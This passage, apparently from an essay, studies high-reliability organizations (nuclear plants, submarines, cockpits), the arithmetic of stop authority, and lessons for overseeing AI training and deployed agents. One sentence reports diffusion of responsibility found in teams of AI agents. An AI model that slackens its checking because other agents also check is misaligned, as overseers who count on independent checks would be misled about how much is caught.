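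Bigley and Roberts thought that the bureaucracy made the flexibility possible, and Klein and colleagues came to much the same view about doctors. Strangers can swap jobs quickly if each knows what the job involves and whom it reports to. This explanation is persuasive, but the fire study, like the carrier research, did not include a less successful case for comparison. Changing jobs in mid-emergency also has drawbacks. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Leadership Task Transitions in Emergency Response Multiteam Systems*, Luciano, Fenters and colleagues (2021) used recordings of simulated mass-casualty incidents to study leaders who leave one task for another, and they have reservations about the practice, as the title suggests.

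### Stopping work at Diablo Canyon

Some emergencies at a nuclear plant unfold in minutes, but most errors there develop more slowly. A technician may follow a procedure that contains a mistake, or an engineer may rely on a drawing that no longer matches the pipes. Such faults can go unnoticed for years, and correcting them involves revising documents as much as working on equipment.

The Berkeley group studied this work at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, report that a team began in early fall 1989, had almost unrestricted access to the site for six months, and interviewed about a hundred managers, supervisors, operators and union representatives. They chose a plant that was running well and warn that it does not represent the industry.

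The radiation protection staff have the power closest to the sailor's halt. Refueling a reactor exposes workers to more radiation than usual, and a member of this staff who sees a dangerous practice can and should stop the work. Nobody can appeal the decision, and work resumes when people have solved the problem and written it up. The delay may be expensive, since each reactor earned about $100,000 an hour when running. Managers also wanted to cut one refueling from about 90 days to 70, which was worth some $40 million a year, and they completed the next in 58. The staff admitted that calling a halt under such pressure could be awkward. It is probably easier because the plant gave the job to specialists whose duty is to look for trouble, instead of relying on a welder to hold up his own crew.

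About 125 of the 1,100 staff on site also looked for errors, through safety, inspection and quality review. At an estimated $100,000 per position, they cost about $12.5 million, or what one reactor earned in roughly five days. Some of these groups reported to the plant manager or an assistant. Others reported to the company's offices in San Francisco, 200 miles away, so the plant manager could not simply order them to keep quiet about a problem. Groups earned credit for finding errors that others had missed, and some competed to do so.

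When somebody found a fault, the plant convened a group to look for its underlying cause. This happened about 130 times a year. The group included people from every part of the plant that had relevant knowledge, and it usually produced a new or better procedure. The plant had more than 4,500 procedures, and the number was growing by about 10 percent a year.

The political scientist Paul Schulman, who was on the same team, argued in 1993 that managers with little room for error are tempted to lock in performance with detailed rules, fixed lines of authority and strict job descriptions, but that doing so is a mistake. In his view, reliability comes from managing fluctuations in how people work together and from keeping some slack. This at first seems hard to reconcile with the number above.

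The two accounts are compatible if the staff keep arguing about the procedures and rewriting them. La Porte and Thomas found engineers who wanted to write everything down but also assumed that every procedure had a flaw, and who grew nervous when one seemed right. A long rulebook is a record of what people have learned so far only if the staff treat it this way. La Porte and Thomas considered whether the plant was becoming brittle and thought it might not be, but they attributed the right attitude only to the analysts then working there. Those analysts' successors would inherit the procedures without having taken part in the arguments.

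### Who may change a procedure

Staff must follow written procedures to the letter, even though everyone knows that some of them are wrong. A crew that finds a mistake halfway through a repair cannot safely follow the procedure, but it also cannot legally depart from it. Its next step depends on who is allowed to change the procedure and how long a change takes.

Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, compared how two plants, which she calls A1 and A2, handled this problem during planned shutdowns in 1992 and 1993. At A1, neither workers nor foremen could change a procedure themselves. They had to ask an engineer, but the plant had as many of these engineers as foremen and put them in the foremen's offices during a shutdown. The foreman and the engineer both signed the change, usually within a short time.

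At A2, the foreman and crew wrote the change together. If the equipment was important for safety, a committee of top managers had to approve the change first. The committee met every morning, and at other times if a crew was waiting. Its members paid little attention to the technical details and focused on how the foreman and crew had decided that a change was necessary. This division of labor seems sensible, since the managers knew less about the valve than the mechanics did but were in a good position to judge whether the decision had been careful or hasty.

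The plants differed in the same way over planning. A1 spent eighteen months preparing each shutdown and froze the plan four months before it began. After that, managers discouraged even good ideas, because departments had struggled to agree on the plan and one change might reopen the rest. A2 made only an outline plan and let crews and managers settle problems as they arose. A1 is awkward for Schulman's argument because it fixed so much in advance and, as far as Bourrier could tell, worked about as well as A2. But A1 could work with a rigid plan because it had so many engineers and planners on hand to help put it into practice.

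Departments at both plants could block one another. Maintenance crews wanted to get on with repairs, but a shift supervisor from operations had to authorize every job and could refuse if the plant was not in a safe condition for it. Crews resented this, and operators tended to regard every repair as a disturbance. A1 put a planning center of almost a hundred people between the two sides, which kept friction low. A2 let them argue directly, which both sides disliked but thought necessary.

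A2 also gave crew members temporary authority to inspect work. Each week a foreman asked for a volunteer to check the rest of the crew's work. For that week the volunteer reported to the head of quality control instead of the foreman, then returned to ordinary work. The craftsmen told Bourrier that nobody could hide bad work from someone who knew the plant so well. A1 mostly used outside contractors as inspectors, who had less reason to be lenient but presumably knew less about where to look for bad work.

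Bourrier did not measure safety at either plant, so her comparison cannot show which arrangement is better, but it does show why quick approval matters. At a French plant she had studied earlier, workers who expected approval to take too long found their own ways around the rules. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011), which draws on four plants including Diablo Canyon, concludes that some organizational designs invite more rule-breaking than others. If the official route takes a week and the repair is due tonight, the crew will probably improvise and keep quiet about it. The plant then loses control of the repair and never learns that its procedure was wrong.

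Plants cannot change some rules on their own. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a hostile account from 1987, describes technical specifications that each plant negotiates with Washington, which can dictate even how many times a worker turns a screw. A foreman at A2, who could rewrite a maintenance step in a morning, had no power to change these specifications.

### Nuclear submarines

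The United States Navy's nuclear submarines combine very strict central discipline with a duty to question. Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender, who had both qualified as nuclear officers in the Navy, wrote the standard study of them in 1995. According to *Culture and High Reliability*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, they credit a culture that Admiral Hyman Rickover, the founder of the nuclear navy, instilled in its officers, and argue that this culture and the formal structure support each other.

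Drilling Contractor's *Learning from a zero-incident industry* describes one of these habits, which the Navy calls "forceful backup". Crew members share a standard plan and make sure they all understand it, so they can easily see when somebody departs from it. They also have the authority to stop the work early. On this account, the discipline makes questioning easier. A junior sailor who knows exactly what should happen next can challenge an officer by pointing to the plan, which takes less courage than setting his own judgment against the officer's. But like the listeners on a carrier, the sailor may miss an error in the plan itself.

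The evidence here is thinner than for the power plants. Bierly and Spender relied partly on their own service, and the trade article recommends the Navy's methods to oil drillers. The "zero-incident" record can refer only to reactors, because the Navy lost the nuclear submarine *Thresher* with everyone aboard in 1963.

### Inspectors, peers and protected workers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also stations inspectors permanently at each nuclear plant. Diablo Canyon had two, and their office was close to the rooms where managers discussed incidents. At busy times the site had up to 2,000 workers and contractors, so two inspectors could not have found most of the faults themselves.

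The inspectors relied on fines to discourage plants from concealing faults. If a plant reported a fault, they reviewed its proposed solution and might impose a fine. If they found the fault first, they concluded that the plant's own reporting had failed, and the fine could be much larger. La Porte and Thomas describe a small error in an appendix to an engineering drawing that came to light seven years after the plant had filed it. The NRC imposed a substantial fine and made the plant check all its drawings. One radiation manager had adapted to this system by giving visiting inspectors a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and inviting them to check whether the solutions were working.

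La Porte and Thomas had expected a company to do only the legal minimum, and were surprised to find one that set itself higher standards. They credit the engineers' professional pride more than the threat of a shutdown, but the threat still mattered. When an inspector merely expressed hope for a change, managers usually made it even if they thought it unnecessary, and resisted only if they believed it would make the plant less safe. Some time after the fieldwork, the NRC cut the resident inspectors from two to one, apparently because the plant's record was so good. That is a reasonable way to use scarce inspectors, but it weakens the check at the very plants where people are most likely to grow complacent.

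The industry also monitors itself. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, certifies their training and can put considerable pressure on a member that falls short. The utilities have good reason to support it, because a bad accident at one plant would threaten all the others.

Finally, federal law forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns, and workers can go straight to the NRC. They did so at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where managers began cutting costs in the 1980s. *Striving for safety* recounts that staff felt pressure to work closer to the safety margins while maintenance fell behind, and that the NRC was receiving about fifty allegations a year from employees. Employees were willing to go to the regulator, but the number of allegations also suggests that they had given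 up on raising concerns inside the plant. A regulator that receives so many complaints from one site still has to work out which are serious.

These accounts of inspection are decades old. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within eighteen months and to remove burdens it considered unnecessary from its oversight of working reactors. The older studies are still a good guide to how outside inspection works, but they don't show how strong it was by the end of 2026. *Gavin Newsom saved California's last nuclear plant* (Emshwiller, 2025) reports that Diablo Canyon was due to close by August 2025 until Governor Newsom changed course. The plant's Independent Safety Committee provides a further outside check. The California Public Utilities Commission's draft *Resolution E-5399* (2025) lists the members' pay as a retainer of $10,800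 a year plus $270 an hour for meetings, which suggests part-time work.

### Speed, stopping and changing the rule

| | Usual time to correct an error | Who may stop work | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trauma team** | Seconds to minutes | A more senior doctor; a nurse, with the attending's backing | Senior surgeons, several of whom helped write the national manual |
| **Fire command** | Minutes to hours | The commander, or the safety officer if an act is unsafe | The fire chief, within a national system |
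| **Nuclear plant** | Minutes for a reactor shutdown; hours to months for a faulty procedure | Control-room operators, shift supervisors, radiation staff and the NRC | Engineers, or foremen and managers; for some rules, the NRC |

Training an AI model is more like running the nuclear plant than like landing aircraft. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, and its faults tend to show up in logs and test results that people have to investigate before they know whether an odd number matters. Halting the run is expensive and seldom fixes much by itself. A sailor who waves off a plane ends the danger from that landing, but if a safety test fails to detect a dangerous behavior, new models will keep passing it until somebody changes the test.

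For an AI developer, the right to change a rule may matter more than the right to stop work. An engineer who thinks a test is faulty needs what the foreman had at A2: a way to propose a better one and get an answer by the next morning from people senior enough to approve it. If the answer takes a month and the model ships in a week, the engineer will either work around the test or give up.

Fire command transfers less well. A case study for the IBM Center for the Business of Government found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried the standard incident command system but ended up revising it heavily. A structure for directing crews did not suit the agency's task in a crisis, which is to produce authoritative knowledge. An AI developer that is unsure what its model can do has a similar problem, because it needs to find out before it can sensibly give orders.

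The comparison with nuclear plants has limits too. Diablo Canyon's engineers improved their procedures year after year for the same two reactors, while an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has found the flaws in its procedures. Deployed AI systems can also act much faster than a committee can meet. An agent with access to a live computer network might do serious damage in seconds, so whoever supervises it needs something closer to the sailor's power to call a halt, along with a safe state that engineers have prepared in advance.

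## How command and local judgment can be combined in theory

The usual reply to Perrow's dilemma, summarized in *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), is that organizations can switch between central and local control as conditions require. Carriers and trauma teams do this. But the hardest moments require both at once. When something goes wrong on a crowded flight deck, twenty sailors may have to act before anyone can give them orders, and their actions must fit together. A theory of HROs needs to explain how they manage this.

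### Shared premises

Karl Weick gave the best-known answer in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), where he argued that an organization can centralize the premises of its decisions and leave the decisions to the people on the spot. A premise is anything people take for granted when they decide, such as what the organization is for, which dangers matter most, or what a normal reading looks like. The center instills premises through selection, training, stories and long service. If it succeeds, people who cannot consult each other will still make compatible choices, because they reason from the same premises.

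Suppose two air traffic controllers in neighboring sectors lose their phone line. If both have learned to keep aircraft inside their own sector until somebody confirms a handoff, no plane crosses the boundary unwatched, even though nobody has given an order.

Perrow himself had made a similar argument ten years earlier. Leadership Reverie's *You centralize so that you can decentralize* (2025) quotes his 1977 article on bureaucracy: "You decentralize, we might say, by centralizing." He meant that a more bureaucratic organization has more opportunities to let subordinates decide. Weick gave culture the larger role, arguing that written procedures can also replace orders, but only a shared culture leaves people room to improvise when the procedure does not fit.

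The argument eases Perrow's dilemma by having central and local control operate at different times. Central command does most of its work slowly and in advance, while the people near the equipment respond in the moment. For example, a captain may have shaped how the chief handles a particular jammed cable without ever hearing about it.

Weick also argued that the people who run a complex system must match its complexity, or they will miss some of the kinds of trouble it can produce. He therefore recommended better communication, more delegation, and praise for reliability, which is easy to overlook because nothing happens when it succeeds. This part of his theory is in tension with training everyone in the same premises, which makes people more alike, and people who share assumptions tend to overlook the same things. A crew needs enough common ground to act together and enough variety to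 catch its own mistakes, and it is hard to know in advance how much of each is enough.

Dulac and colleagues make two objections to Weick's account of simultaneous centralization and decentralization. The first is that the account is less novel than it sounds, because dangerous industries routinely drill operators in emergency responses. But shared premises would be needed most in the emergencies that no drill covers.

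Their second, more serious objection is that local decisions can each be sensible and still combine into a disaster. They cite the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made the decisions about ship design, harbor design, cargo and passenger handling, the timetable and the operation of the vessel, and none of them knew how their choices would affect the others'. Shared premises can tell people what to aim for, but these people mainly lacked information about one another's decisions, so a stronger common culture might not have saved the ferry.

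Dulac and colleagues also criticize Weick's suggestion that organizations that cannot risk trial and error can learn instead from imagination, stories and simulations. They reply that engineers already do this more rigorously through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and that serious accidents have followed when organizations used cheaper, less complete methods in its place. They are right that stories are a poor way to find hazards, but stories may still be a good way to help tired young workers remember the hazards analysts have found.

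### Attention to one another

Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, tried to explain how people on a flight deck coordinate from moment to moment. They describe a "collective mind", meaning a pattern in how people connect their actions, not a mind that exists apart from the crew. People contribute their own work, picture how it connects with everyone else's, and adjust it to suit the whole. For instance, a sailor refueling a jet might know that a tractor will soon tow another plane through the gap behind the jet, and lay the hose to keep that gap clear. A sailor who refuels the jet just as competently but doesn't consider the other plane could block the gap and cause a collision.

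Weick and Roberts call careful coordination of this kind "heedful", and predict that errors become less common as it increases. Their theory covers some of what the argument about premises left out. The people whose decisions led to the Zeebrugge accident did their own jobs but had no adequate picture of how the jobs fitted together. However, heedful coordination is probably easiest within a single room or deck, where people can see and hear each other. It is probably harder to maintain between departments that affect one another months later, because a ship's designer may never meet the person who later sets its timetable.

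Weick also questioned whether Perrow was right to treat complexity and coupling as fixed features of a technology. According to Haavik and colleagues, he argued from the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife that both can change with the situation. If so, a system might become dangerously tightly coupled for ten minutes and then loosen again, and people's behavior under pressure could affect whether it tightens or loosens. This makes Perrow's theory less fatalistic but harder to test, because nobody can say beforehand which systems count as dangerous.

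### Five habits

*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) shifted the focus from the structure of these organizations to how their members think, and identified five habits.

Preoccupation with failure means treating small lapses as possible signs of something larger. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, describes it in *Organizing for Reliable Work* as assuming that "each day will be a bad day". Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the first simple explanation of a problem. Sensitivity to operations means keeping track of how people are actually doing the work. Commitment to resilience means maintaining the skills and spare resources to recover from errors that get through.

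The fifth habit, deference to expertise, bears most directly on command. It was originally called "underspecification of structures", which describes how the organization deliberately leaves open who will decide a given problem, so that the problem can be passed to someone who understands it. The current name refers to the people with rank, who must then defer to that person.

Deferring to an expert takes several steps, and any of them can fail. Somebody must first recognize that a problem is unusual. People must know who understands it, which is difficult if staff change often or work in separate buildings. The person in charge must then yield early enough for the expert's judgment to matter, and everyone must know when normal command has resumed. The relevant expert may change as the problem does. An electrician might be the right person to decide about a switchboard fire, but somebody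 else might know more once the smoke reaches a fuel store.

Deference to expertise means using relevant expertise wherever it sits in the hierarchy, as *Mindful organizing in patients' contributions to primary care medication safety* describes it. Other summaries often get this slightly wrong. MRO's *Five Principles of High Reliability Organizations* (2022), from a body that oversees the reliability of part of the North American power grid, describes it as listening to "your experts on the front lines", but the expertise may be elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues list it as "deference to experience", but long experience with ordinary problems may be little help with a strange one. At the Baltimore trauma center, the relevant expertise was usually at the top. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* found that on two nuclear-powered carriers, men at even the lowest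 levels could make important decisions.

### Explanation or description

The habits fit carriers and well-run nuclear plants, but it is less clear that they explain why those organizations are reliable. Researchers derived the habits largely from organizations they already thought successful, and it is easy to find such habits in an organization once it has succeeded. After an accident, an investigator will nearly always find a warning that somebody missed and conclude that the organization was not preoccupied enough with failure. If people judge whether an organization has the habits by how well things turned out, the habits cannot be used to predict which organizations will be reliable.

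A theory that recommends moving authority around needs to distinguish good shifts from bad ones before anyone knows the outcome. In May 2000, a fire that the National Park Service had set on purpose in New Mexico escaped and burned into the town of Los Alamos. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) lists "shifting command" among the weak points that failed when the wind rose. On an aircraft carrier, shifting command is supposed to be a strength. The two cases may well differ, since carrier crews rehearse their shifts and the people at the fire had to cope with unexpected changes in staffing.

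The wider debate between Perrow and the HRO researchers had the same problem. Leveson and colleagues find no agreed way to decide whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the long decline in crashes proves the HRO researchers right. Haavik and colleagues report that the argument eventually faded without a resolution.

*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) tested the habits by surveying children's hospitals about how far they had put high-reliability practices into effect and comparing the answers with an index of serious harm to patients. The overall score had no statistically significant association with harm. Its odds ratio, which is below 1 when harm decreases as scores rise, was 0.91, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.05. Higher scores on the safety culture part of the survey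 had a statistically significant association with less harm (odds ratio 0.63, 95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95).

This is weak evidence in either direction. The analysis included only 25 of the 95 hospitals invited, the overall result leans the way the theory predicts, and a study that tests several components has a fair chance of finding one that looks important by luck. The survey also used a model of hospital "maturity" that covers leadership as well as culture, so it did not test the five habits alone. It does give some reason to doubt that adopting the whole program is enough to make an organization safer. If the culture result holds up, it fits Weick's emphasis on what people take for granted. He kept that emphasis in *Doing No Harm*, written with Vogus and Sutcliffe, which describes safety culture partly as directing attention to the premises that affect safety.

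The habits therefore describe what careful organizations do, but they have not been proven to cause those organizations' records. Even without field data, however, we can partly work out by arithmetic whether it helps to have many watchers and to let any of them stop the work.

### The arithmetic of stopping

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real organization.

If five people watch an operation and each independently notices a fault with probability 0.6, all five miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. If any of them may stop the work, the organization stops about 99 percent of its faulty operations.

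Now suppose that watchers may only report what they see, and that a warning has to pass three superiors before anything stops. If each superior forwards it with probability 0.8, all three forward it with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The organization then stops 0.99 × 0.512, or 51 percent, of its faulty operations, even though no superior is especially negligent.

Watchers can also raise false alarms. Suppose each one wrongly sees a fault in 2 percent of sound operations. The probability that all five stay quiet is 0.98⁵, or 0.904, so watchers with stop authority would needlessly halt 9.6 percent of sound operations. If superiors pass on false alarms at the same rate as true ones, the chain of command would halt 0.096 × 0.512, or 4.9 percent, of sound operations.

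The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that one operation in 1,000 has a fault. In a million operations, stop authority halts about 990 of the 1,000 faulty ones, and the chain halts about 507. Stop authority also halts about 95,980 of the 999,000 sound operations, and the chain about 49,140. Stop authority therefore halts 483 more faulty operations and 46,840 more sound ones, or about 97 extra needless stops for each extra fault caught. It is the better rule if an accident does more than about 97 times as much harm as a needless stop.

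Waving off a plane uses some fuel and a few minutes, so carriers pass this test easily. A needless shutdown of a reactor is more expensive. A Diablo Canyon reactor earned $100,000 an hour, so losing a day cost $2.4 million. On these numbers, an accident would have to cost at least $233 million to justify the rule. A core meltdown would easily cost more than that, but many smaller faults would not.

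Superiors who cannot tell true alarms from false ones discard both in equal proportion, so they discard about 97 false alarms for every true one, however many superiors there are. A chain of such superiors is never the best arrangement, because the organization would do better to act on every alarm if an accident does more than 97 times as much harm as a needless stop, and to ignore all alarms if it does less.

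Stop authority is harder to justify when superiors can tell true alarms from false ones. If each superior forwards 95 percent of true alarms but only half of the false ones, the chain of command stops 85 percent of faulty operations and needlessly halts 1.2 percent of sound ones. An accident would then have to be about 595 times as bad as a needless stop to justify letting juniors halt work themselves. The case for giving them that authority is therefore strongest where their superiors know no more than they do about the problem, or cannot find out in time.

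The threshold also depends on the rate of faults. If only one operation in 2,000 had a fault, the threshold would roughly double, from 97 to 194, because a larger share of the stops would be needless. As an organization becomes very safe, its managers may therefore find the stop rule increasingly irritating, and they will be able to point to a long list of needless halts.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

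In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general form of this trade-off by comparing two ways of arranging fallible people who accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project must win approval from a lower office and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept a project on its own, so a project that one firm rejects gets a second chance at the other.

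If each office or firm approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p* − *p*². The polyarchy's probability is always higher, by 2*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose each office or firm approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. The polyarchy would then accept 96 percent of the good projects and 51 percent of the bad ones, while the hierarchy would accept 64 percent and 9 percent. The polyarchy suits situations where missing a good project is the worse mistake, and the hierarchy suits those where accepting a bad project is worse.

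Stop authority fits this scheme if the "project" is continuing an operation. Everyone watching must consent, at least by staying silent, and a single objection ends the operation. This is the acceptance rule of a hierarchy, although the people applying it may be the most junior on the ship. When warnings have to climb a chain of command, any one superior can keep the operation going by failing to pass the warning on, so continuing is as easy as getting a project accepted in a polyarchy. An operation may therefore be much easier to continue under a steep chain of command than under a rule that sounds egalitarian, so an organization chart can be misleading about safety.

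*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. When each of five watchers has stop authority, *k* is five. If *k* is four, the work stops only when at least two of them object.

With the illustrative numbers, requiring two objections stops 91 percent of faulty operations. The rule misses a fault when no watcher notices it, which has a probability of 0.010, or when exactly one does, which has a probability of 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 0.077. It needlessly halts only 0.4 percent of sound operations, because two watchers rarely raise false alarms about the same operation.

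| Rule | Faulty operations stopped | Sound operations halted |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one of five watchers may halt** | 99% | 9.6% |
| **Two of the five must object** | 91% | 0.4% |
| **A warning must pass three superiors** | 51% | 4.9% |
| **The same, with superiors who can tell true alarms from false** | 85% | 1.2% |

The two-objection rule does better than both versions of the chain in both columns. A single-objection rule is better than a two-objection rule if an accident does more than about 1,200 times as much harm as a needless stop, or if there is no time to find a second objector, as when a plane is seconds from landing. Where a long shutdown would do much more harm than a brief pause, an organization could let anyone call a pause but require a second opinion to extend it.

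Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should grow by less than the committee does. The number of objections needed to halt work should therefore rise as more people gain the right to object. With fifty watchers and the same 2 percent rate of false alarms, a single-objection rule would halt 64 percent of sound operations. Carriers seem to avoid this problem, presumably because sailors raise false alarms far less often than one time in fifty. A company that let thousands of office workers halt a project would need either a very low rate of false alarms or a narrower rule, such as Diablo Canyon's, which let specialists halt dangerous radiation work.

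The economists' model leaves out a good deal. Screeners send only a yes or a no, so they can't explain what looked wrong. Their error rates also stay the same whatever the structure, whereas a sailor who fears punishment will notice a fault and say nothing. The model does include the effort of checking. A lower office in a hierarchy can reject a project before a higher one spends any time on it, but under stop authority everybody has to watch every operation. Carriers limit this extra work because many of the people listening to the arresting-gear crews are doing other jobs at the same time.

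### Duplication and its limits

An older case for several watchers comes from the study of government. In a 1969 article on redundancy, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that some duplication makes an organization dependable, against reformers who had long regarded overlapping agencies as waste. He borrowed the argument from engineers, who can build a reliable system from unreliable parts by arranging them so that one takes over when another fails. The chance that all of them fail together shrinks quickly with each addition, as it does from 0.4 with one watcher to about 0.01 with five. Landau saw the United States Constitution, with its separate branches and two levels of government, as a design of this kind. Someone who removed the overlap to improve efficiency might not learn its purpose until something failed.

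Landau's argument requires that the parts fail independently. Dulac and colleagues describe a case in which the parts failed together. In the 1980s, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to each one without the sealing rings. Having three engines protects a plane against a random fault in one of them, but not against a mistake that the same people repeat on all three.

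An added safeguard can cause an accident. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Scott Sagan later found cases in the archives on nuclear weapons where redundancy had backfired.

Adding people may also make each one try less hard because the others are there. A lone inspector who knows that nobody else will look may be more careful than any of five who share the job. If a lone inspector would catch 90 percent of faults, five inspectors would still do better unless each one's chance of noticing a fault fell below about 37 percent, since 1 − 0.63⁵ is about 0.90. But if effort does fall that far, managers may not realize it, and they may take more risks because they believe five people are checking. Researchers have found this diffusion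 of responsibility in teams of AI agents too.

Shared blind spots set a firmer limit. Suppose that 10 percent of faults are invisible to all five watchers, perhaps because they all learned the job from the same faulty manual. With stop authority, they catch 99 percent of the other faults, or 89 percent of the total. Ten watchers with the same blind spot would catch just under 90 percent, and adding more could never raise the total above 90. One outsider who notices half of what the original five cannot see would raise it to about 94 percent. Once an organization has a handful of competent checkers, it usually gains more from adding someone with different training than from adding someone who thinks as they do.

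The shared premises that, in Weick's argument, let people act together without orders also make them more likely to overlook the same fault. An organization that selects, trains and promotes people to see the world in one way may coordinate very well while its calculated 99 percent detection rate is really 89 percent, or much lower. It cannot measure this shortfall from the inside, because faults that nobody sees do not appear in its records.

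Leveson and colleagues point out that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that removing a hazard is usually cheaper. If a connector fits only the right socket, nobody has to watch for crossed wires. But design can remove only the hazards that somebody thought of, so some faults will still get past both the designers and the people watching for them.

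Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposed limiting how far such a fault can spread by breaking risky systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepted that this would be inefficient. An unnoticed fault might then ruin one unit but leave the others working. He did not think every technology could be divided this way, and in a later essay for The Montreal Review, *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he counted existing nuclear plants among the exceptions.

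## What experiments, surveys and statistics show about rank and speaking up

The authority to stop an operation is useful only if people use it. In the earlier arithmetic, five watchers stopped 99 percent of faulty operations because each noticed 60 percent of faults and always objected to them. If rank keeps each watcher quiet half the time they notice a fault, the group stops 83 percent, and if it keeps them quiet four times out of five, the group stops 47 percent.

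Most research measuring how much rank silences people was done in cockpits, and most research on what organizations can do about it was done in hospitals. A remedy might get juniors to speak up more, get leaders to act on what they hear, or reduce harm. Studies often don't separate these outcomes, but juniors can speak up more without leaders acting on it, and leaders can act without reducing harm.

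### Captains who fail in a simulator

Harper, Kidera and Cullen reported in 1971 that captains at an American airline had feigned subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches in bad weather. About a quarter of the simulated planes hit the ground because the co-pilot did not take over. Some co-pilots may have hesitated out of deference, but others may not have realized in time that anything was wrong, because a captain who has quietly stopped functioning looks much like one who is concentrating.

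The UN aviation agency's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* describes a British study, reported in 1984, that simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations. It concludes that training pilots to cope with incapacitation can virtually eliminate the risk. A healthy captain who is wrong is harder to deal with, because he or she can argue back.

Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents*, describe an experiment on this harder case by Behrend and Dehais (2020). In it, 62 airline pilots made a simulated approach with a tailwind that required a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and trying again. Only about half did so. Among pilots monitoring the other pilot, captains were significantly more likely than co-pilots to start a go-around, but there was no significant difference between captains and co-pilots at the controls.

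This is the most direct evidence that rank discourages people from correcting their superiors, because it largely separates the effect of rank from that of skill. The co-pilots seem to have judged the wind about as well as the captains when the decision was theirs, but they were less likely to act when that meant overruling a captain. However, a sample of 62 pilots, divided by both rank and role, may be too small to detect a real difference in judgment.

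### Who was flying

Airline captains and co-pilots usually take turns flying. While one flies, the other's job is to monitor the flight and challenge mistakes. If rank made no difference, the captain would be flying in about half of all accidents.

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found a much higher share. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, reviewed 37 from 1978 to 1990 in which it had found the crew at least partly responsible. The captain was flying in 30 of them. Captains often take the controls in bad weather and usually steer on the ground, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might explain why the captain was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot flew half the time, the captain would be flying in at least 13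 of 15 accidents by chance about once in 270 tries.

The NTSB nevertheless drew no conclusion from who was flying. Of the 302 crew errors it found, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague. These occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and most were failures to catch an error that had helped cause the crash. But investigators could not tell whether the silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing, and only the second would show that rank keeps people from speaking up.

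Crew members challenged bad decisions less often than procedural errors. The NTSB recorded no challenge to 28 of the 51 errors it classed as tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach, compared with 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. Questioning a captain's judgment is probably more awkward than pointing out a missed item. It is also harder to be sure a decision is wrong. When the error is a failure to act, there may be no obvious moment to speak.

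In 11 of the 15 accidents with usable records, the pilots were on their first day flying together. At the two airlines that supplied comparable figures, such first days made up only about 7 and 30 percent of crews' working days. A NASA simulator study had also found that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not. An airline could therefore make correction easier by keeping crews together longer, without changing anyone's rank.

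Becker and Ayton repeated the analysis with 841 accidents and incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020. The captain was flying in 71 percent of them, and in 80 percent of those that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. The sample is much larger than the NTSB's, but Becker and Ayton could establish who was flying in only 37 percent of the events that met their criteria. They also counted the captain as flying whenever the captain took over from the co-pilot or both pilots used the controls at once. Counting all those cases as the co-pilot's instead would lower the captain's share to 58 percent.

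To check whether pilots split the flying evenly, they looked at collisions with birds and other animals, which should happen equally often whoever is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of the 30 collisions. That fits an even split, but it also fits the captain doing anywhere from about 28 to 66 percent of the flying, so the check is weak.

If accidents are more common when the captain is flying, co-pilots keeping quiet is only one possible explanation. A 2018 review by Beveridge and colleagues found that who was flying had some effect in 16 of 18 studies, and offered three explanations. A captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions, a co-pilot has less experience to draw on when monitoring, and a co-pilot may hesitate to contradict a superior. In an older NASA experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying, which supports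 the first explanation.

Becker and Ayton's data are mixed on the third explanation. If silent co-pilots were the main problem, poor teamwork should have been more common when the captain was flying. This was true of the aircraft losses but not of all events taken together.

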